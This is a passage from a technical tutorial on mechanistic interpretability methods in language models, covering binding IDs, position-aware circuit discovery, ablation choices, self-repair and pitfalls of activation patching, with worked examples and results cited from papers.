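Two results also partly exclude absolute position. The patches worked between prompts of different lengths, and the keys for each label formed tight clusters across such prompts. The second result is stronger evidence because the patches moved queries and keys together, so they would also have moved any positional code the two shared.

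Using random letters removes the familiar labels, but the two explanations still don't imply different attention patterns. They do in a variant that Nanda describes in a post introducing the study, where the researchers shuffle A, B, C and D among the answers. If the second line is labelled D, a head that tracks position attends to that line, while a head that tracks the letter B attends to a different one. It is an open question how far any of this applies to other models. The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* disputes a related explanation for the Llama 3 models, though its analysis covers only heads that affect the output directly.

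### Binding names to attributes

After reading that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, a model has to keep track of which country belongs to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it gives the two members of each pair the same abstract label, a binding ID. It marks this ID by adding one vector to the activation at the name and another to the activation at the country. If $k$ is the number of the pair, the activation at a country $a$ is

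$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

and the activation at a name $e$ is $f_E(e) + b_E(k)$. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same ID as Bob.

Under the formula, subtracting the average activation of first countries from that of second countries cancels out the countries and leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the countries' IDs without changing the countries themselves. The table shows the accuracy for LLaMA 30B, averaged over 100 contexts with two pairs each.

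| IDs exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping the IDs on one side makes the model answer with the other person's country. Swapping them on both sides restores the right pairs, which general damage could not do. Random vectors have almost no effect.

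In another test, Feng and Steinhardt kept the activations fixed but changed their assigned rotary positions, gradually moving the two names, or the two countries, past each other. The answers hardly changed, apart from a slight preference for countries at later positions, so the model was not matching names and countries by their distance or location in the text. The binding ID still depends on order, because it marks a pair as the first or second, but earlier layers had already written this mark into the vectors, and it moved with them. They also found a question-answering task in which models use a different mechanism, so binding IDs aren't universal.

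In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether retrieval by the order of the pairs still works in longer lists. They chose two prompts so that each candidate signal would lead to a different answer. The first prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the second prompt into a run on the first.

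| What the copied vector passes on | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| The pair's place in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The researchers call the first three routes positional, lexical and reflexive. Something like the reflexive route is necessary for "Who loves tea?". A token can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at *Tim* contains nothing about tea that the question could match. An earlier step must find the right name and create a pointer to it.

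The answer *pie* is ambiguous because the copied vector might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. The two possibilities predict different outputs when *pie* doesn't occur in the original prompt, since a pointer would then have nothing to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this confound and report a separate experiment that they say resolves it.

In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional route alone determined Gemma 2 2B's answers near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive routes had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that the positional signal pointed to, which suggests that the signal was imprecise. The pattern was similar across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, two of them tested on ten tasks and the rest on two.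 A formula that combines all three routes reached 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities.

These results are consistent with those of Feng and Steinhardt. A list of two pairs has no middle, where the positional route could fail, so a test with two pairs can support a claim only about short lists. The patch in *Mixing Mechanisms* replaced the whole residual stream at one token, so it shows which signals the model uses but not which heads pass them on.

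### What pooling positions does to a circuit

These studies chose the tokens at which to intervene. Automated methods for finding circuits usually don't distinguish between tokens. They score each edge, meaning a connection from one component to another, and keep the ones with the highest scores. Edge attribution patching estimates how the model's performance $M$ would change if the edge from $u$ to $v$ had its value from another prompt:

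$$g(u, v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the other prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive $M$ is to the input of $v$. The method then adds up the scores from all token positions.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that summing an edge's scores across tokens can cause. Suppose an edge scores 6 at one token and −5.5 at another. The total is only 0.5, so the method may drop an edge that matters a lot at both tokens. Or suppose one edge scores 5 at a single token and another scores 0.4 at each of 15 tokens. The second edge has the higher total, 6, so it takes the first edge's place in the circuit even though it matters little at every token.

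To measure the first error, the team ranked the edges for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small twice, once letting scores of opposite sign cancel and once preventing it. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. To measure the second error, they ranked edges by the sum of their scores across positions and then by their largest score at any position, and 17.5% of the top edges differed. When they applied the same ranking method to different parts of the data, only 3.9% and 3.6% differed, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between methods.

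Haklay and colleagues' method scores every edge separately at each position, including the links through which a head reads from earlier tokens. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. The resulting circuits had what the paper calls "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" than those from the pooled method, but were about as faithful, meaning that they reproduced the full model's behaviour about as well on their own. Part of this reduction follows from the method's design, because a pooled circuit has to include an edge at every position even if the model needs it at only one.

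Prompts of different lengths need another step, because the tenth token doesn't play the same role in each. The researchers divide every prompt into labelled stretches, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and add up the scores within each stretch. In tests with two language models and three tasks, this also gave a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than ignoring position. Divisions produced by a language model did about as well as handmade ones.

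Which differences the method can detect still depends on the labels. Scores with opposite signs can cancel within a stretch or between examples. If the labels are "indirect object" and "subject", and the dataset has both name orders, the first name is the indirect object in half of the sentences and the subject in the rest. A head that always attended to the first name would then seem to divide its attention between the two roles. To find a signal about order, the researcher should score the two orders separately.

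### Building a swap that changes one signal

1. **Write down the value of every candidate signal in the original prompt.** In the sentence about John and Mary, the repeated name is John. He is the first name, stands before "and" at the second token, and recurs eight tokens later.

2. **Find a variant that changes each value alone.** The table lists some possibilities, with the changed values in bold.

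| Variant | Repeated name | Order | Side of "and" | First position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob ..., Alice | **Alice** | first | before | 2 | 8 |
| Six extra tokens at the front | John | first | before | **8** | 8 |
| Four extra tokens between the mentions | John | first | before | 2 | **12** |
| John alongside Mary ..., John | John | first | **none** | 2 | 8 |
| Anna, John and Mary ..., John | John | **second** | before | **4** | 8 |
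| Mary and John ..., John | John | **second** | **after** | **4** | **6** |

The last row is the ordinary name swap, which changes four values. The row above it is a better test of order, though it also moves John by two tokens. The variant with extra tokens at the front tests whether that shift matters. When no variant changes a signal alone, the researcher can change everything except that signal, as Kissane and colleagues did.

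3. **Predict the answer for each signal before patching.** Take the head outputs from "Anna, John and Mary" and patch them into the original sentence. If the heads pass on order, they should now direct attention away from the second name, Mary, and the logit difference should fall. If they pass on the side of "and", it should stay about the same. Where possible, each signal should lead to a different word, with another word for a patch that has no effect.

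4. **Run the model on every variant without patching.** If it can't do the task there, as with Chinchilla's numbered labels, the heads may not be producing the usual signal at all.

5. **Patch the same heads at the same word in every variant.** This should be the same word in the sentence's structure, even if its token number has changed. One variant should leave all the candidate signals as they are, for example by changing only *store* to *park*. If patching from that one already lowers the logit difference, the patch itself is doing some of the damage.

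6. **Combine the changes.** With two signals, the researcher needs the original, each change alone and both together. If the effects add up, as they nearly do for the S-inhibition heads, each signal can have its own weight. If they don't, the effect of one depends on the other, and a single weight for each would be misleading.

7. **Repeat the swap at several places in the list and for each head separately.** The first and last items alone would have hidden the weakness of the positional route, and patching four heads together can't show which of them carries the name and which the place.

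## Removing a head without creating the effect

Researchers usually test whether a head matters by ablating it, which replaces its output with another vector, even if that vector is all zeros. The choice of vector can decide the result, and a poor choice can make an unimportant head look essential. Later layers can also compensate for the lost output and make an important head look unimportant.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

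Suppose a head's output consists of two numbers. The first is 5 on every prompt. The second is 2 when the right answer is *Mary* and −2 when it is *John*, and the two answers are equally common. On a *Mary* prompt, the head outputs (5, 2), and the researcher can replace this output in several ways.

| Ablation | New output | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | No constant and no information about the answer |
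| Mean | (5, 0) | The usual constant and no information about the answer |
| Resample, from a *John* prompt | (5, −2) | The usual constant and the wrong answer |
| Resample, from another *Mary* prompt | (5, 2) | The same as before |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output on prompt $x$ into an average and a variation, $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In these terms, resample ablation replaces $\delta(x)$ with the variation on another prompt.

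Suppose a head outputs two numbers, the first always 5 and the second depending on the answer. If the claim is that the head passes on the answer, only the second number is relevant. But zero ablation also removes the 5, which was always present when the later layers were trained. A later neuron might activate when the first number plus some unrelated signal exceeds 6, so a signal of 3 is normally enough. After zero ablation, the same signal no longer activates the neuron, whatever the answer is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still give relevant later components inputs unlike any they received in training.

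Normalisation can spread the effect of removing a head to the rest of the residual stream. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything else ends up larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the remainder grows by 5%. The new logit is $(15 - 0.5) \times 1.05 \approx 15.2$, so removing a helpful head has raised the logit.

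Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the factor on all of these tokens. Using means instead reduced it on about 99% of them, and using resampled outputs reduced it on 91%. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. For some other heads, the three methods changed the factor by similar amounts.

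Mean and resample ablation have weaknesses too. The head in the example never writes the mean, (5, 0), so a later component could respond to it unusually. A resampled output is one the head does produce, but it may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed about the prompt. Its effect also depends on which prompt it came from, so the researcher needs to average over several prompts.

### What the mean leaves in place

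Replacing a head's output with its mean removes only the information that varies across the dataset used to compute the mean. In the formula for the S-inhibition heads, the repeated name's position has a weight of 2.31 and the name itself 0.99, for a total of 3.30. If the repeated name always comes first in the dataset, the names average out, but the mean still contains the position. Assuming the formula also applies to averaged outputs, the logit difference would then fall only to 2.31, and the heads would seem to matter much less than they do. If both name orders were equally common, it would fall to about zero.

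Another option is to average the head's output over prompts that lack the relevant property. For indirect object identification, these could be sentences with three different names, so that none is repeated. A mean over general text would also remove the signal, but it would remove any information the head writes about the type of sentence too, which may be irrelevant to the claim.

The researcher also has to decide whether to average over token positions. A separate mean for each position keeps anything the head always writes at that position. A single mean removes this, but it replaces the head's output at a name, a comma and the final word with the same vector.

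Using a separate mean for each position can fail when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt has a 20th token, the mean at position 20 is the head's output on that prompt, so replacing the output with the mean changes nothing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, avoid this by using one mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. When they replace outputs with zeros instead, they leave the output at the start-of-text marker unchanged, because the marker is the same for every prompt and heads often attend to it by default.

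### An induction feature in Gemma 2 2B

In an informal experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B in May 2026, the choice of method decided whether there was a circuit at all. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 and looked for features related to induction. Each of the 2,000 test prompts had a random beginning, a pair "A B", a short gap and then A again. One feature, F15289, was much more active on these prompts than on matched controls. It was also active on ordinary phrases with repeated words, such as "not too hot, not too cold".

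To find the head responsible for the feature's activation, the experimenter zeroed the heads of layer 12 one at a time. Zeroing head 3 (L12H3) cut the activation by 57%. Zeroing head 6, which mattered most for the model's accuracy on the prompts, cut it by only 12%. The confidence intervals for the two heads didn't overlap. The experimenter had half drafted an account of a circuit with one head and one feature before trying to replace each head's output with its mean over the same prompts instead of zero.

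| Ablated head | Change in F15289, zero | Change in F15289, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under mean ablation, no head changed the feature by more than about 14%, and removing head 3 slightly increased it, so there was no longer evidence of a one-head circuit. Using more prompts would not have revealed the problem; it would only have narrowed the confidence intervals around the 57%. The two methods sometimes agree, even in the same layer. Ablating head 6 reduced a second feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods.

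The experimenter's explanation is that head 3 had never output exactly zero before, so the model reacted unpredictably. Another possible explanation is that the mean preserved head 3's signal. Every test prompt ended in a repeated token, so if head 3 always signals at that position that the token has occurred before, the mean could include that signal. How much of it remains depends on whether the experimenter averaged over the final token alone or over all positions. Using means from prompts without repetition, such as suitable controls, would settle this. The mean-ablation result removes the support for the one-head circuit, but it doesn't show that head 3 has no role in the feature.

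The experimenter also notes that the study covered only one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder, used artificial prompts and didn't include resample ablation. The qualitative result held for three separately trained autoencoders, but the percentages come from a single run. The experimenter couldn't tell whether many heads each contribute a little to the feature or whether any one of several heads is enough, but thought the first was more likely, with about 60% confidence.

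### Comparing the methods across a whole model

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Suppose a model relies entirely on one component to choose between two answers. If the component's information is missing, a well-calibrated model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If the model instead receives the component's output from a prompt with the other answer, it will be certain of the wrong answer and its loss will be infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the model relied on the information.

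To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that harms task performance least. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean output. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

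The experiments covered all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They also included counterfactual ablation as a comparison, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with random, distinct names.

| Method | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal increase as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
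| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

The three- to ninefold differences in the last column are between each common method and optimal ablation. The average losses for zero, mean and resample ablation are within a factor of 1.5 of one another. Zero ablation differs more in how it ranks the components, which matters when choosing heads for a circuit. Counterfactual ablation isn't a perfect standard, though, because its replacements still depend on the prompt and can preserve useful information.

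Li and Janson attribute the whole gap between optimal ablation and the other prompt-independent methods to spoofing. But an optimal constant fitted to a single template can contain any information that helps on all of that template's prompts, including the answer's usual position. A mean over one template has the same weakness, though it may be worse in optimal ablation because the fitting selects for such a constant.

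The choice of what replaces a head's output sometimes makes no difference to the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3+3 should give 7. Ablating the identified heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or outputs from ordinary addition prompts. General damage to the model would not easily explain this switch to ordinary addition.

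Other findings depend on resampling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which ablated everything outside its circuits, reports a small advantage for circuits on the range of inputs they came from. The advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. It also vanished under zero ablation, but the larger models got almost nothing right under that method, which left little to compare. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) used only zero ablation and acknowledges that its main contrast between two kinds of model could reverse under another method.

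### When later layers make up for the loss

A small drop after ablation is also ambiguous. Every component adds to the residual stream, so if we hold the normalisation factor fixed, each one adds its own contribution to a token's logit. This contribution is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when we ablate the component and let all later layers respond.

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda call the difference self-repair:

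$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4.$$

Later components have recovered 1.4 of the lost 2.0 logits. The table shows two ways in which this could happen.

| Case | Head | Later component | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablation | 2.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
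| Erasure, before ablation | 2.0 | −1.4 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Erasure, after ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

In the backup case, another component replaces part of the head's contribution when the head is removed. In the erasure case, a later component cancels most of the head's contribution in the intact model, and stops when the head is removed because there is nothing left to cancel. Ablation gives the same result in both cases, but the head's net contribution in the intact model was 2.0 in the backup case and 0.6 in the erasure case.

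In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of this ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers, which would make the total effect larger. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

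Late MLPs tended to lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. The researchers who first described backup heads, in the circuit for indirect object identification, suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation.

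Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual recall is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using resampled outputs, in several models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in later layers still showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so a researcher can't correct for it by assuming a fixed rate, such as 70%.

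Some of the repair came from normalisation, without any change in what later components do. On average, normalisation recovered roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda capped extreme values and treat the figure as a rough guide. A few neurons also made a large difference. For one head in Llama 7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often worked by erasure, and different prompts involved different neurons.

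Rushing and Nanda say that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, but they describe this as anecdotal. Their measurements also cover only direct effects, so heads that act through other heads, like the S-inhibition heads, could show a different pattern.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that partial erasure also happens without any ablation. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, consecutive layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern developed during training and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

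To check that the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's output before passing it on. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the second layer write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. They caution that this last effect might come from a separate repair mechanism, and that such extreme changes don't occur in normal use.

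The study covers whole layers, so it can't show how much correction a particular head receives. It still matters for interpreting the Gemma experiment, because that experiment measured its feature directly after layer 12, before layer 13 could remove any of it. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the subject of many circuit studies, so later layers may respond to ablation differently in other models.

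### Choosing a follow-up test

When two measurements of a head disagree, the direction of the disagreement suggests what to test next.

| Observation | Possible reason | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Zero has a large effect, mean a small one | Later layers need the head's constant output, or the mean still contains the signal | Take the mean over prompts without the signal; repeat the zero ablation with normalisation held fixed |
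| A mean over one template has a small effect, a mean over varied prompts a large one | The head passes on something that the template fixes, such as position | Vary only that property in the prompts behind the mean |
| Mean has a small effect, resample a large one | The replacement supplies wrong information | Check whether the model now prefers the other prompt's answer |
| The direct effect is large, the total effect small | Backup, erasure or normalisation | Compare each later component's contribution before and after |
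| The direct effect is small, the total effect large | The head acts through later components, or the ablation does general damage | Change the head's output only where one later component reads it |
| Several heads each have a small effect | They may do the same job | Ablate them together |

All of these tests depend on the code changing the intended head. It doesn't do so if it acts after the output projection, which mixes the heads together.

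For the fourth row, ablating the later component as well as the head can distinguish backup from erasure. In the earlier example, the logit drops by the full 2.0 if the later component was a backup, but the drop stays at 0.6 if it was erasing the head's output. If normalisation is responsible for the repair, holding its factor fixed should make the repair disappear.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that ablating heads one at a time can miss much of their combined effect. Zeroing four heads in a model's first layer individually lowered accuracy from 0.843 to between 0.596 and 0.831. Those four drops add up to 0.366, but zeroing the heads together lowered accuracy by 0.692. Removing four other heads from the same layer made almost no difference. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one of the four could not have changed what the others computed. Their work may have overlapped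 from the start, or each single ablation may have lowered the right answer's score without changing which answer ranked first.

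## Moving activations from one prompt to another

A researcher can use activation patching to change one piece of information and leave the rest alone, provided the two prompts differ only in that piece.

### Working out a recovery figure

In the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, because its answer, *Paris*, is the one under study. The Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure how far a clean activation restores the clean answer when they copy it into the corrupted run. If $D$ is the logit of *Paris* minus that of *Rome*, dividing the improvement by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the recovery:

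$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The table works this out for some invented logits.

| Run | Paris | Rome | Difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| Patched, component A | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patched, component B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.375 |

Component A's patch raises the score for *Paris* and lowers the score for *Rome*. Component B's patch leaves the score for *Paris* unchanged but still has a recovery of 0.375, because it lowers the score for *Rome*. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive. The corrupted run usually scores the wrong answer much higher than the right one, so any damage that makes the model less certain raises the logit difference. They recommend checking the two answers' scores separately.

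Measuring the right answer's probability can miss heads that work against that answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on indirect object identification, the corrupted runs gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant about −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads known to work against the right name scored −0.022 and went undetected, whereas measuring the logit difference detected both.

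Researchers also normalise in other ways. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, an effect of 1.0 means the patch completely removed the model's preference. A figure of 0.8 can therefore mean that a patch restored most of a behaviour or destroyed most of it, depending on the normalisation.

### The direction of copying

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that the results can differ. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly.

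| Circuit | Denoising one component at a time finds | Noising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs input from both A and B, restoring A doesn't change the output while B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, as with backup heads, corrupting A doesn't change the output while B is still clean. *PatchLens* gives a simple interpretation of an unchanged output, which is that the relevant information was elsewhere. That interpretation would be wrong when restoring A in the first circuit and when corrupting A in the second.

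A successful denoising patch can also make a component seem responsible for computation done by earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. A head copies information about *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's clean output into a run on two random words restores *Prize*, although the head and both words are still corrupted. The copied output already contains the result of the earlier steps. For the same reason, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives full recovery, so it can't show where the computation happened.

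Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using path patching, which lets the copied activation reach only one later component, to work out the order of the steps. Suppose A affects the output and B reads from A. Ordinary patching can't distinguish A acting through B from A acting directly while B merely strengthens its signal. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output can distinguish them, because it has an effect only if A acts directly.

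### What the two prompts have in common

Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted one is "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts.

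The same paper lists what different corruptions trace in the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The clean answer is *Mary*, the second name.

| Corrupted names | Difference from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob ..., Alice | All the names, with the same roles in the same places |
| John and Mary ..., Mary | The answer and its place |
| Mary and John ..., Mary | The answer, but not its place |
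| John and Mary ..., Alice | Whether any name is repeated |

The choice of corrupted prompt matters, for example, when a head always copies the second name. If the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John ..., Mary", the head writes *Mary* in the clean run and *John* in the corrupted one. Patching in its clean output raises the logit of *Mary*, just as it would for a head that copies the name that occurs once. If the corrupted prompt is "John and Mary ..., Mary", the head writes *Mary* in both runs, so the patch has no effect.

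Any accidental difference between the prompts causes the opposite problem, because a component that carries it can appear to do the task being studied. If the answer is ten tokens from the end of every clean prompt and fifteen from the end of every corrupted one, a head that passes on that distance can look as if it identifies the answer. If the clean names are common and the corrupted ones rare, a head that passes on how familiar a name is can also produce recovery. Choosing both sets of names from the same pool, with similar frequencies and the same number of tokens, removes the difference in familiarity.

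Unequal lengths also misalign the copied activations. *reward-lens* compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the two may differ in length. The library cuts the saved activations to the length of the run that receives them and copies them position by position. If one answer has an extra word near the start, every later position receives the vector of a neighbouring word, and a large effect may reflect only this mismatch. A useful check is to patch between two prompts that have the same answer but differ in length, because any effect can't come from the answer.

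The choice of which token to change can also affect which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second *John*, patching missed most of the three name-mover heads. When they changed the first *John* and *Mary* instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying several narrow differences between prompts when exploring what a component tracks. Prompts used to confirm a whole circuit should vary everything the circuit is supposed to use.

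### Adding noise or swapping tokens

Some researchers corrupt a prompt without writing a second one. They add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens to obscure a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar phrase of equal length, such as "The Colosseum". Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

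One test of factual recall used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored the MLPs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16, which had supported the view that the model retrieves facts in its early and middle MLPs. When tokens were swapped instead, the peak was barely noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens.

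Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. With noise, windows of three, five and ten layers had peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. These peaks reflect the layers' combined effect, so a claim about one layer requires patching that layer alone.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the two methods detected different heads, all of which belonged to the known circuit. But with noise, a duplicate-token head in the first layer appeared to harm performance, when it normally helps. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention to the first *John*, probably because the head reads the noisy embedding directly.

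The name movers' attention also suggests that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. After a token swap, they did the same for the new right name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads, whose output steers the name movers away from the wrong name, recovered all of the logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) and about half after noise (0.49).

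Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanism. They don't claim that results obtained with noise are false. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak, since swaps did on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. They recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable replacements exist. A swap also makes a change that the researcher can state, such as replacing one landmark with another, whereas noise changes the landmark, its grammatical role and how normal the input is all at once. Heimersheim and Nanda add that if the noise is only slightly weaker than the original amount, the model may still answer correctly, which leaves nothing to restore.

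### Patching a single direction

A head's or MLP's activation can contain several kinds of information, so researchers often want to patch only one of them. Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $a$ and $b$ are a component's activations on two prompts, patching from the first prompt into the second along $v$ gives

$$b' = b + (a \cdot v - b \cdot v)\,v.$$

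The rest of $b$ stays the same. Distributed alignment search trains the direction $v$ until patching along it produces the answer the researcher wants.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the answer even at a place in the model that doesn't normally affect it. The direction can combine a "disconnected" part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" part, which could affect the output but is normally constant.

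Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and no later component uses it. The second would change the answer if it became large enough, but it is 0 on every prompt. So $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. Along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two projections are about 0.707 and −0.707, and the patch gives

$$b' = (-1, 0) + 1.414 \times \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

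The second number is now 1, a value it never has on real prompts, and the answer changes. Copying the component's whole activation would have replaced $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$ and had no effect. Copying either number alone would also have had no effect.

MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns the token's vector into 3,072 numbers and then compresses these to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

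Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that encode the position of the names in the indirect object task, just after the S-inhibition heads. They trained one direction in the layer-8 MLP, which contributes little to the known circuit, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect later computations. In the table, 0% means that the patch left the logit difference between the right name and the other name unchanged, 100% means that it reduced the difference to zero, and more than 100% means that the other name had the higher logit on average.

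| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

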